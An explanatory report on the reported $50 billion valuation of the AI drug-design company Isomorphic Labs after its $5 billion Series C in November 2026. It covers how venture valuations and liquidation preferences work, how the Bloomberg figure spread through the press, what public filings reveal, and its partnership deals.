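# The reported $50 billion valuation of Isomorphic Labs in November 2026

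## Isomorphic Labs and how a private company is valued

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design medicines. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, set it up in 2021 as an offshoot of its AI laboratory DeepMind. On 17 November 2026 the company announced that it had raised $5 billion from investors. Earlier that month Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, had reported that the round would value Isomorphic at about $50 billion. The company has not published a valuation, and it had no drug in human trials when it raised the money.

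A valuation of this kind comes from the price a few investors paid for new shares. Understanding it requires some knowledge of the business and more knowledge of how such shares are sold.

### The company

Isomorphic grew out of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind released together in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Predicting these interactions is more useful for drug design than predicting shape alone, since most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), the company's own unpublished set of models, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), also estimates how tightly a compound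 will bind, so that chemists can choose which compounds are worth expensive laboratory tests.

*DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (Pratty, 2026) recounts an interview in which Colin Murdoch, the former president of Isomorphic Labs, gave practical reasons for making it a separate company. He said that drug design needs chemists, pharmacologists and biologists, and that DeepMind had no career ladder for them.

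Isomorphic has two ways to earn money. Pharmaceutical companies pay it to design drugs under contract, and its named partners are Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. It also develops its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune disease. *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company aims to license these drugs out after early-stage trials. Under such a license, a larger firm typically pays for the late trials and sells the drug, and the inventor collects a share. Isomorphic might therefore receive only part of the profit from even a very successful drug.

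Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, founded Isomorphic and is still its chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, wrote for The Next Web on 5 November 2026 that Hassabis "also runs Google DeepMind", but he had given up that job three months earlier. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told staff of the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which Google published. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and kept the leadership of Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Nolan (2026) reported the same moves for Fortune in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. If anything, the correction helps the case for Isomorphic, since Hassabis told staff that the new arrangement would leave more time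 for it.

### From target to approved drug

A drug program starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers then look for a candidate, a molecule that acts on the target and could plausibly become a medicine. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Isomorphic Labs said this first stage takes the industry six years on average and claimed that AI can shorten it to months.

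The later stages depend on animals, patients and regulators, so a better design model shortens them much less. Apart from the six-year average, the lengths below are rules of thumb, and the times for individual drugs vary widely.

| Stage | What happens | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | Researchers choose a target and find a molecule that acts on it | 6 years |
| Preclinical | Laboratory and animal tests show whether people can safely try the drug | 1 to 2 years |
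| Phase 1 | A small group takes the drug, mainly to test safety and dose | 1 to 2 years |
| Phase 2 | Patients take it, and doctors look for first signs of benefit | 2 to 3 years |
| Phase 3 | Large groups take it, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment | 2 to 4 years |
| Review | A regulator examines the results and decides on approval | About 1 year |

On these figures the whole path takes 13 to 18 years, including 7 to 12 after the candidate is discovered. If Isomorphic is entirely right about the first stage, it saves between a third and a half of the total, but still faces a long wait for income from sales. Most candidates also fail. Nolan's 2025 article cites a chance of success that is sometimes just 10% once trials begin. Murdoch said then that the company hoped to improve those odds as well as the speed, but only trials can show whether it has.

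Isomorphic's own drugs are still in the preclinical stage, its president, Max Jaderberg, said at a conference in early November 2026. He described the company as in its "first innings". In January, Hassabis had expected the first clinical trials by the end of the year. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026) reports that Hassabis, asked again when the round closed, gave no new date but said that regulatory submissions were on track and that there would be more to announce in 2027. If the first trial starts in 2027, the table implies a first approval between about 2033 and 2037. Cancer drugs sometimes reach approval sooner because regulators can approve them provisionally on early results.

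### Three funding rounds

Private companies pay for years like these by selling new shares in successive rounds, which investors label Series A, B, C and so on. Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced its first outside funding on 31 March 2025 and did not give the round a letter. On 12 May 2026, it announced a Series B three and a half times as large (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). On 17 November, it announced a Series C more than twice the size of the Series B (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

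| Date | Round | Amount | Led by | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First outside round | $600 million | Thrive Capital | GV, Alphabet |
| May 2026 | Series B | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| November 2026 | Series C | $5 billion | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet and all earlier investors |

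The three rounds total $7.7 billion. That sum excludes whatever Alphabet spent on the company between 2021 and early 2025; the first announcement described Alphabet as an existing investor. It also includes an unstated amount of Alphabet's own money, invested directly and through its investment arms, GV and CapitalG.

The price set in the Series C is better evidence of Isomorphic's value than a figure Alphabet had chosen alone would be. The two lead investors, Greenoaks and Sequoia, were new to the company, and lead investors ordinarily negotiate the price. A parent company buying more shares in its own offshoot is hardly an independent judge of what they are worth.

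### How a round sets a valuation

Shares in a listed company change hands all day at a price anyone can look up. A private company has a fresh price only when somebody buys shares, which for most means a funding round every year or two. By convention, investors and journalists then apply the price of the newest shares to all the shares there are:

valuation = price of one new share × total number of shares

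*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) uses the example of Square, a payments company that has since gone public. In October 2014 Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. It then had 388 million shares, counting employees' stock options and options it had not yet granted. Multiplying 388 million by $15.46 gives $6 billion, and the financial press reported Square as a $6 billion company, although investors had paid $15.46 for only 2.5% of the shares.

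The formula gives the post-money valuation, which includes the cash just raised. Subtracting that cash gives the pre-money valuation, the value placed on the company before the investment. Reports often quote one number without specifying which it is, as The Next Web's two articles on Isomorphic do with the $50 billion.

Suppose, for illustration, that Isomorphic had 900 million shares before the Series C. If $50 billion is the post-money figure, the earlier holders' shares account for $45 billion of it, or $50 a share. The new investors' $5 billion buys 100 million shares, or 10% of the new total of 1 billion. If $50 billion is the pre-money figure, the original 900 million shares are worth $50 billion, or $55.56 each. The $5 billion then buys only 90 million shares, the post-money valuation is $55 billion, and the new investors own 9.1%.

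Each share is 11% more expensive if the $50 billion is a pre-money valuation than if it is post-money. Gornall and Strebulaev call post-money the main valuation metric of the venture capital industry, so the $50 billion is more likely post-money, and the calculations below assume it is. In that case, $5 billion of it is the cash the investors put in. The other $45 billion is the price of the existing business and whatever remained of the earlier $2.7 billion.

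### Why the headline can exceed what the company is worth

Multiplying one price by all the shares makes sense if all the shares are alike. In a company like Square they are not. Venture investors usually buy convertible preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference: a right to repayment before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company or it winds up. In the simplest version the investors choose, at the time of a sale, between taking their original money back and converting to ordinary shares to take their percentage. They will pick whichever is larger. For an investment I at a post-money valuation P, and a sale at price X, Gornall and Strebulaev write the payout as

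max { (I / P) × X, min { I, X } }

For Isomorphic, the investment (I) would be $5 billion and the valuation (P) would be $50 billion. The next table compares the new investors' payout with that of a plain 10% stake, assuming that they have this simple preference and are paid first.

| Sale price of the company | Plain 10% stake | Stake with preference | Left for all other holders |
|---|---|---|---|
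| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $25 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion |

If Isomorphic Labs were sold for $10 billion, four-fifths below the headline valuation, the new investors would still get back their full $5 billion, rather than the $1 billion that a tenth of the sale price would bring. Everyone else would bear the whole loss. This holds even if the earlier investors rank equally with the new ones, because the three rounds raised $7.7 billion in total, which a $10 billion sale would cover.

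So the investors' $5 billion bought a tenth of the company and some protection against a bad sale. Ordinary shares lack that protection and must be worth less than the new ones. The headline valuation nevertheless counts every share, including those of founders and employees, at the price of the new shares. A stock market flotation is a partial exception, because preferred shares generally have to convert to ordinary ones when a company lists. The protection then lapses unless the investors have negotiated an exemption.

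Gornall and Strebulaev measured how much difference this makes for American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found 156 that met their criteria and had usable certificates of incorporation for 135. These are the legal charters that set out what each class of share is entitled to, and the researchers employed three lawyers and three law students to extract the terms. They then built a model that treats each share as a claim on the company's uncertain future price. In the model, the company's value varies randomly and widely, with an assumed volatility of 90% a year, until a sale, a flotation or a failure, which comes after four years on average. The charter determines what each class of share receives in every possible outcome. The researchers then solve for the company's "fair value", the total value today at which the newest shares are worth exactly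 what investors paid for them.

All 135 companies had fair values below their headline valuations. In the 2017 working paper, the headline valuation exceeded fair value by 50% on average and by 37% for the median company. The final version, *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020), puts the average at 48%. A company overvalued by 48% is worth about two-thirds of its reported valuation. Nearly half the companies, 65, had fair values below $1 billion and so were not unicorns by that measure.

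Square was among the worst cases. Its newest investors had priority over all other shareholders and a promised 20% gain if the company listed. With those terms included, the model's estimate of Square's value was $2.2 billion, compared with the $6 billion reported in newspapers. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, and those investors received $93 million of extra shares in compensation. The listing price valued the company at $2.66 billion before counting the new money raised. That was much closer to the model's estimate than to the reported figure, though one case proves little about a model.

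The working paper also models a hypothetical company whose funding round has almost the same proportions as the one reported for Isomorphic. The company raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and its investors have the simple preference and no other special rights. The model values it at $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. Scaled up fifty times, this is $5 billion raised at $50 billion, with a fair value of about $39 billion. Priority over earlier investors raises the overstatement to 36%, a guarantee that investors get their money back in a flotation raises it to 56%, and a right to twice their money in a sale raises it to 94%. At 94%, a $50 billion headline valuation would correspond to a fair value of roughly $26 billion.

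There are reasons to expect Isomorphic's overstatement to be relatively small. The company reported that investors oversubscribed the Series C, so it would have had little need to offer them extra rights. Uber, which gave its latest investors few such rights, had an overstatement of only 12% in the 2017 paper. Isomorphic may also stay private for longer than the model's average of four years, which would probably reduce the overstatement. When Gornall and Strebulaev doubled that average, the median overstatement fell from 37% to 29%. An overstatement of 12% to 30% would put the company's value at $39 billion to $45 billion, but this range is a guess that applies results from an entirely American sample to a British company.

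The correction is also limited because the model assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their own shares and calculates everything else from that price. If Greenoaks and Sequoia were too hopeful about AI-designed drugs, the "fair value" is too high as well. Contract terms can explain the difference between the $50 billion valuation and a fair value of $39 billion, but whether either figure is sensible for a company with no drug in trials depends on its drugs and the income they might bring.

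Isomorphic has not yet announced enough for outsiders to do even the contractual part of this calculation. Its Series C announcement gives the investors' names and the amount raised, but not the share price, the number of shares or the terms, so it is unclear whether the new investors have a liquidation preference. The terms are most likely to appear at Companies House, the public register where British companies normally file the rights attached to their shares.

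## Press reports of the $50 billion figure

The $50 billion figure appears to come from a single news organisation, Bloomberg, which reported on the fundraising twice before it closed.

Bloomberg published its first report on the funding talks on 8 October 2026. 董 summarised it for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, in *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the talks were at an early stage and that the round would value Isomorphic at $40 billion or more, possibly as much as $50 billion. They cautioned that the details might change, and Isomorphic did not respond to a request for comment. Bloomberg did not specify how much money the company wanted or who might provide it, as Deutscher noted in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (2026).

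On 4 November, Rebecca Torrence and Natasha Mascarenhas reported for Bloomberg that Isomorphic was in talks to raise about $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. They again cited people familiar with the matter, who said that the financing had not closed and that details could change. Dina repeated the report for The Next Web a day later and said the publication had not independently verified it.

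Over four weeks, the reported valuation changed from a range of $40 billion to $50 billion to a single figure of $50 billion. Strong demand could explain the change, since the company later reported that investors had oversubscribed the round. Sources may instead have passed on the highest price discussed. Outsiders cannot tell from the reports alone which happened.

### How one report became many

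In October, two headlines based on the same Bloomberg article gave different valuations. Semafor's headline, *Alphabet's biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026), used the bottom of the reported range. Later the same day, Deutscher's headline for SiliconANGLE used the top. Both are defensible summaries, but a reader who saw only the headlines might think the valuation had risen by a quarter in a few hours. In November, Dina wrote in a headline that the valuation "could hit" $50 billion, which suggests a maximum. Bloomberg had reported "about" $50 billion, which could also mean slightly more. No report appears to specify whether the figure is pre-money or post-money.

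The November figure also spread quickly in Chinese. 东方财富网's *Alphabet旗下Isomorphic Labs洽谈融资约50亿美元，估值或达500亿美元* (2026), on a large finance portal, appeared early on 5 November, Chinese time. It credited the news site Jiemian and attributed the figure only to unspecified reports. 金融界's *Isomorphic Labs洽谈融资约50亿美元，估值或达500亿美元* (2026) appeared three hours later. It credited a different outlet, Cailian Press, and carried a notice that AI had generated the text from third-party data. Neither portal named Bloomberg, but both almost certainly drew on its report, directly or indirectly, because they gave the same two figures in almost the same words within hours of it.

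On 5 November, a reader could have found the figure in The Next Web, two Chinese portals and the two Chinese news services those portals credited, all apparently in agreement. Their agreement adds no evidence, because all five relied on Bloomberg's sources and would be wrong if those sources were.

After the round closed, press reports differed in whether they treated the valuation as uncertain. 王 (2026), in *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生*, wrote on 19 November that media had earlier put the valuation at about $50 billion and that the company had not disclosed one. A day later, 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (2026) gave a valuation of more than $50 billion as fact and cited no source. The figure may have come from a private source, or from adding the new cash to a $50 billion pre-money valuation, but more likely the qualifications were lost in the retelling. The same article describes Hassabis as chief executive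 of Google DeepMind, a job he gave up in August.

Reuters, which has the means to check the figure independently, reported only that the company declined to disclose its valuation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. That neither confirms nor denies Bloomberg's figure. The press evidence for $50 billion therefore consists of Bloomberg's two reports, which may rely on some of the same people.

### What the sources could have known

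Quite a few people learn the price of a large private funding round, including the company's executives and directors, its main shareholders, the investors who bid (losers as well as winners) and the lawyers on each side. The most informative document is usually the term sheet, a short summary of the deal that the company and the lead investor agree on before lawyers draft the full contracts. It normally states the amount, the valuation or share price, and special rights such as a liquidation preference. Someone who has heard only the company's pitch knows the valuation the company is asking for, which may differ from the one in the term sheet.

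The timing is a reason to trust the November report more than the October one. Early talks usually come before a term sheet, so October's range of $40 billion to $50 billion was probably an asking price or a spread of possible offers. Deutscher described it as a valuation that Isomorphic was "eyeing". Contracts for an investment of this size generally take weeks to prepare, so the parties had very likely agreed on a price by 4 November, 13 days before the announcement.

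Bloomberg's phrase, "people familiar with the matter", does not show which side the sources were on, and most people who could know the price would like it to look high. A high valuation helps a company recruit staff whom it pays partly in shares, and an early leak of the number encourages other investors to bid at that level. Existing investors can report a gain to the people whose money they manage. A new investor who is still negotiating would prefer a lower number and less publicity, which may attract rivals and push up the price. After signing the contract, that investor also benefits from a high number.

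A source with these motives is more likely to choose a flattering figure than to invent one. Others in the deal could contradict an invented figure, and reporters tend to stop trusting a source who has misled them. But a source could round $47 billion up to "about $50 billion", quote the post-money valuation because it is larger, or leave out any protections that make the new shares worth more than the ordinary ones. Bloomberg's report could be honest and accurate in any of these cases.

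### What the closing of the round confirmed

Bloomberg was right about the details that outsiders can check. It reported talks for about $5 billion, and Isomorphic then announced exactly that sum.

Bloomberg had been similarly accurate in the spring. On 8 May, its *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) cited unnamed people who said the company was in advanced discussions to raise more than $2 billion, with Thrive Capital set to lead. Four days later the company announced a $2.1 billion round led by Thrive (Bloomberg, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design*, 2026). The 8 May article also showed some care with evidence. It attributed the round's size and leader to several people, and it correctly reported Alphabet's participation but attributed that to just one.

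People who knew the size of a round this accurately were probably in a position to know its price, because the two normally appear in the same document. But their accuracy about the size is weaker evidence for the price than it first seems. Everyone involved could expect the company to announce the sum within weeks, so there was little to gain from exaggerating it. By contrast, Isomorphic had not disclosed a valuation in March 2025, as Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s AI Drug Unit Raises $600 Million From OpenAI Backer* (2025) noted at the time, and Hassabis declined to give one in May 2026, according to 董. A source in November could reasonably expect the company not to disclose one again, and might have exaggerated the price without anyone noticing, at least until the company filed details of its new shares.

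The successful predictions therefore show that Bloomberg's sources were close to the deals, but not that they were right about the price. The investors probably paid a price close to the one reported. A cautious range for the valuation runs from $40 billion, the bottom of the October estimate, to $55 billion, the post-money valuation if the reported $50 billion excluded the new cash.

### How far the valuation rose after May

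董 described the October talks as a sharp jump from the valuation of the previous round, but noted in the same article that Hassabis would not say what that valuation was. There appears to be no first-hand report of the May figure, even from unnamed sources, so measuring the jump requires a third-party estimate.

Dealroom, a company that sells data on start-ups, lists valuations for Isomorphic of $2.4 billion in March 2025 and $8.4 billion in May 2026. Each is exactly four times what Isomorphic raised that month ($600 million and $2.1 billion), which suggests that Dealroom used a rule of thumb. According to Dealroom's *Glossary & definitions*, the valuations it uses for private companies are "either announced or estimated by Dealroom based on benchmarks". Isomorphic announced neither valuation, so both are presumably estimates. The glossary does not give a multiple, but multiplying the sum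 raised by four is the same as assuming investors bought a quarter of the company each time.

A better estimate would start from a fact about the deal. PitchBook, another database of private companies, calculates valuations from corporate and regulatory filings where it can, and puts the usual margin of error at 5% to 10%. If the filings lack the necessary data, its researchers may use public news. For example, if a press release states that an investor bought 10% of a company for $10 million, they record a post-money valuation of $100 million and mark it as estimated. Isomorphic has not announced what percentage of the company its investors bought.

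Dealroom's apparent rule of valuing a company at four times the amount raised is unreliable here. It would value Isomorphic at $20 billion in the $5 billion November round, less than half of what Bloomberg reported. It is far more plausible that the new investors bought much less than a quarter of the company than that Bloomberg's sources were wildly wrong, because a company with more willing investors than it needs can raise a large sum by selling a smaller stake. If the investors in May also bought much less than a quarter, the $8.4 billion estimate is too low.

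The valuation appears to have risen sixfold in six months when Dealroom's May figure is compared with Bloomberg's November figure. Much of that rise comes from the different methods behind the two figures. Applying the fourfold rule in both months gives a rise of 2.4 times, from $8.4 billion to $20 billion, which reflects only the larger sum raised. Using Bloomberg's $50 billion instead of the rule's $20 billion multiplies the result by another 2.5.

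A newsletter summary gave a guess of $15 billion to $20 billion for the May valuation. If the May investors bought 10% of the company for their $2.1 billion, the valuation would have been $21 billion. The 10% figure is only for comparison, as it is the stake that $5 billion buys at a post-money valuation of $50 billion. The table shows the increase under each assumption.

| Assumed valuation in May 2026 | Basis | Increase in headline valuation by November | Increase in share price by November |
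|---|---|---|---|
| $8.4 billion | Dealroom's listing, four times the sum raised | 6.0 times | 5.4 times |
| $15 billion | Low end of the newsletter's guess | 3.3 times | 3.0 times |
| $20 billion | High end of the newsletter's guess | 2.5 times | 2.3 times |
| $21 billion | A 10% stake for the May investors | 2.4 times | 2.1 times |

The last column is the better measure of how much investors' view of the business changed. A headline valuation rises whenever a company raises money, even if investors think no better of its prospects. Dividing the $45 billion pre-money valuation by the May valuation gives the change in share price, provided the company issued no other shares in between.

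Someone who invested in May could have roughly doubled their money on paper by November, or multiplied it by more than five. The increase could also be smaller than any in the table, since nothing published rules out a May valuation above $21 billion. Even an exact May valuation would be an imperfect starting point. 董 writes that much of the money in that round reportedly came from Alphabet, Isomorphic's parent company, and not from outsiders making a fresh assessment of the company.

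## What the company and public records disclosed

Isomorphic announced the Series C on 17 November 2026 in a press release that named ten investors but gave no price. Public registers can sometimes supply the price, but only if one knows which legal entity sold the shares. This is harder to establish for Isomorphic than for most British start-ups.

### The announcement

Greenoaks, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and "several other new investors", whom the company did not name, joined the round. All the earlier backers invested again, and Isomorphic Labs described Alphabet's participation as "continued significant investment".

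The company also called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than $5 billion. This is mild evidence that the price was not too high for the market, since some investors got fewer shares than they wanted or none. But the company did not say how much investors offered, and investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect a popular round to give them only part of their request.

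Isomorphic said it would spend the money on improving IsoDDE, extending its models into new areas of biology, working with partners on the mechanisms of disease, and building computing and laboratory infrastructure. It did not say how much of the $5 billion would go to each. Some of the money will also pay for an organisation to run clinical trials. This could affect the valuation, because a company that can test its own drugs does not have to license them out so early, and would therefore keep more of the profit from successful drugs while bearing more of the cost of failures.

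The lead investors gave reasons for investing but not for the price. Greenoaks founder Neil Mehta called drug development "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale" and praised the accuracy of Isomorphic's models. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia said the company was turning advanced AI into a growing set of drug candidates. Neither said in the press release what those candidates might earn, though investors rarely do in such statements.

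Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had more than 20 programs under way and wanted a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year", as Dina reported. The US regulator approves roughly 50 new drugs in a typical year, from all companies combined. Hassabis presumably meant designing hundreds of drugs, most of which would never be approved. Investors who believed even part of this would still pay far more than the existing programs could justify. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the price or terms of the shares.

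The company did not disclose its valuation, as Bloomberg and Reuters both noted. It also did not disclose how much of the $5 billion came from Alphabet, how much of Isomorphic Alphabet still owns, or what rights the new shares carry. On the day of the announcement, pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) put the company's paper value at "an estimated $50 billion" without saying whose estimate it was. The figure appears not to have been confirmed or corrected by early December.

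### Which company the investors own

When a British company issues new shares, it has a month to file a return at Companies House. The return gives the number of new shares, the amount paid for each and the company's total number of shares. For an ordinary start-up, anyone can multiply the price by the total and get the headline valuation.

Isomorphic Labs Limited (company number 13223825) issued shares on 3 September 2024, 31 March 2025 and 31 August 2025, according to the British register filings listed in Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*. Isomorphic announced its first outside funding round on 31 March 2025, so Thrive Capital and the other investors may have bought shares in the British company that day, and the filing may show what they paid.

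They more likely bought shares in an American parent company. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reported that the British company had raised £182 million in August 2024 from its immediate holding company, a US entity that Alphabet owned. The British company probably issued the 3 September shares in return for that money. If outside investors put their money into the US entity in March 2025, it could likewise have bought new shares in the British company to pass the cash on. The August 2025 share issue also looks like a transfer within the group, since Isomorphic announced no outside round that summer.

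The membership of the British company's board also suggests that another company's board makes the important decisions. Companies House's *ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED* shows that two directors took office on the day the company was incorporated in February 2021. Endole's list of connections links one to DeepMind's British holding company and the other to Fitbit's British company, so they look like Alphabet's regular appointees. In spring 2026 the company still had two directors, each with five years' service, according to CorpSignals' *Isomorphic Labs Limited*. Neither Hassabis, the chief executive, nor anyone from Thrive, which led the $600 million round, had joined the board, although chief executives usually have a board seat and investors that lead a round of that size usually ask for one.

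Endole also lists Alphabet as the British company's controller. British law requires companies to register anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes. An unlisted American holding company does not qualify for that register, so the British company must instead name whoever controls the holding company. Alphabet's entry is therefore compatible with a US parent between the two companies. If the entry was up to date in late 2025, Alphabet kept control after the first outside funding round.

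Endole counted one shareholder in late 2025, but that count may not include the outside investors. The latest confirmation statement then on file, the yearly filing in which a company updates its list of shareholders, was dated 23 February 2025, five weeks before they arrived. The company filed another in February 2026, which CorpSignals marks as containing updates. Either a new shareholder or the shares issued in 2025 would count as an update, so the label does not show whether the company had a new shareholder.

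CorpSignals also states that Isomorphic has no registered owner because no shareholder holds as much as 25%. This is probably an automated misreading of a blank field. If the claim were true, Alphabet would have lost control before the Series B, but Bloomberg still called the company "Alphabet Inc.'s Isomorphic Labs" when that round closed.

The Californian law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) advised Isomorphic on the Series B. This adds only a little to the case for a US parent, because American firms also advise on sales of British shares.

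If investors do hold shares in the parent, the British returns will not show the valuation, even after the Series C money reaches London. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary can buy one new share for $5 billion or 5 billion new shares for $1 each and still own all of it, so the share price does not indicate what the subsidiary is worth. Any liquidation preference would also be in the parent's documents and would not appear in a Companies House search.

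### American records

The best record of the price would then be the parent's certificate of incorporation, the type of document Gornall and Strebulaev used. A US company normally has to amend its certificate before it sells new preferred shares, and the amendment usually states their original price. Most venture-backed companies incorporate in Delaware, where anyone who knows a company's name can order a copy.

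Share marketplaces use the same method. *Isomorphic Labs IPO*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge, says Forge estimates post-money valuations from certificates of incorporation. For Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, Forge lists a price of $53.57 a share and a valuation of $11 billion, which implies about 205 million shares. Forge's entry for Isomorphic, last updated in July 2025, had neither a price nor a valuation. The missing price and valuation are weak evidence that no certificate existed, because the entry also lacked the total raised, even though Isomorphic had announced it months earlier and a news item on the same page mentioned it.

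There might be no useful certificate. Alphabet has organised some of its ventures, including the self-driving car company Waymo, as limited liability companies. An LLC files a very short public document and sets out its investors' rights in a private agreement. If Isomorphic's parent is an LLC, its share terms could stay private until someone leaks them or the company prepares to go public.

A Form D would be less informative. Companies send this notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately under a common exemption, usually within 15 days of the first sale. It gives the seller's legal name, its directors and the amount sold, but has no field for a valuation or a price per share. For Isomorphic, it would mainly help identify the parent, so that one could look for the charter.

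Alphabet's accounts might indirectly indicate the valuation. Under US accounting rules, a parent that sells part of a subsidiary but keeps control does not record a profit on the sale. It adds the outsiders' share of the subsidiary's net assets to a line called noncontrolling interests, and the rest of what they paid to its own equity. With both amounts for Isomorphic alone, an analyst could estimate the stake that outsiders bought and hence the valuation. But companies usually report these amounts for all their subsidiaries together, and even $5 billion is small for Alphabet. Alphabet's 2026 annual report, expected early in 2027, will be the first to cover the Series C. If Alphabet gave up control, it would have to revalue its remaining stake at market value and report the gain, which would provide much better evidence of the valuation.

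Mutual fund disclosures are another possible source, because American funds regularly publish the number and value of the private shares they hold. Dividing the value by the number gives a price per share. None of the investors that Isomorphic named is a mutual fund, but one of the unnamed new investors could be.

The UK Sovereign AI Fund, which invests public money, published a notice about its investment in August 2026, three months after Isomorphic had named it as an investor (Sovereign AI, 2026). The notice gives no amount, stake or valuation, but it shows that the fund had aims besides profit. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, stressed that Isomorphic is "being built in Britain", and the fund offered access to supercomputers and help with visas. An investor that wants to keep a company in the country may accept a higher price than one that cares only about returns.

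### Alphabet as both owner and buyer

Some of the $5 billion came from a company that already owned much of Isomorphic, so the total is a poor guide to how many outsiders accepted the price. Press coverage has sometimes blurred the distinction between existing owners and outside investors. Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, counted all $7.7 billion from the three rounds as money "from outside investors". In May, Reuters' *Google-Spinoff Isomorphic Raises $2.1 Billion to Scale AI-driven Drug Discovery* (2026) listed Alphabet's CapitalG among the new backers.

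Whether Alphabet prefers a high or a low price depends on how much it invests. A high price means it gets fewer new shares for its money, but also that outsiders take a smaller part of what it already owns. If Alphabet owns a fraction *a* of the company before the round, the pre-money valuation is *V*, and Alphabet contributes *c* of the $5 billion, then in billions of dollars

Alphabet's stake after the round = (a × V + c) / (V + 5)

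Isomorphic has not published *a* or *c*. The table compares a post-money valuation of $25 billion with the reported $50 billion, assuming that Alphabet and its investment arms owned 80% beforehand.

| Alphabet's contribution | Its stake at $25 billion | Its stake at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 72% |
| $1 billion | 68% | 74% |
| $4 billion | 80% | 80% |
| $5 billion | 84% | 82% |

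If Alphabet supplies 80% of the new money, matching its current stake, it keeps 80% of the company whether the valuation is $50 billion or $500 billion. If it supplies less, a higher valuation leaves it with a larger stake. New firms led the round, so Alphabet probably supplied less than 80% and therefore had a reason to want a high valuation.

The earlier outside investors, such as Thrive and Temasek, are in a similar position on a smaller scale. A firm with no existing shares gets a smaller stake for the same money when the valuation is higher. A $1 billion investment buys 4% of the company at a valuation of $25 billion and 2% at $50 billion.

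The decisions by Greenoaks, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz to invest are therefore the best evidence in the round that the price was reasonable, and its strength depends on how much they invested. If the two lead investors put in $2 billion between them at a $50 billion valuation, they judged 4% of Isomorphic, with whatever protections came with it, to be worth $2 billion. That would be a serious commitment, but it would still reflect the opinion of two firms, and a company with more offers than it needs can choose the most optimistic investors.

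Outside investors tested the November price more than the May price. Thrive, an existing shareholder, led the Series B in May, and Hassabis told Bloomberg that returning to a familiar investor was deliberate. "We didn't want to spend months road-showing," he said, according to Quartz (2026). With less competition for the shares, the May price may have been lower than other investors would have paid. Part of the rise since then could come from a wider search for buyers rather than a change in Isomorphic's prospects.

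In the same interview, Hassabis said that a full separation from Alphabet was "definitely one of the options". If the company separated through a stock market listing, it would have to publish its ownership and share terms, and investors unconnected to Alphabet could trade its shares daily.

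## Income from partners and the company's accounts

A stock market listing would also require Isomorphic to publish accounts for the whole group. For now, evidence about its income comes from the announcements of four partnerships and the annual accounts of its British company.

### The four partnerships

Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced its first partnership, with Eli Lilly, on 7 January 2024. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront, which Isomorphic keeps whatever happens, for work on several targets that neither company has named. Lilly will also owe up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments if programs reach agreed points, and royalties on sales of any resulting drug. The press release's headline gives $1.7 billion as the value of the whole deal, while its text gives that figure as the maximum for milestones alone, a difference of at most $45 million.

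On the same day, Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced a contract with Novartis for three targets. Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront, up to $1.2 billion in milestones, and some of the research costs. In February 2025, Isomorphic Labs (2025) reported that Novartis would add up to three more programs "on the same financial terms", but gave no new amounts.

Much less is public about the two contracts from 2026. On 20 January, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a partnership with Johnson & Johnson that covers several targets and several kinds of drug, including small molecules and antibodies. The press release does not mention any payments. The companies also did not disclose the disease areas, according to pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt*.

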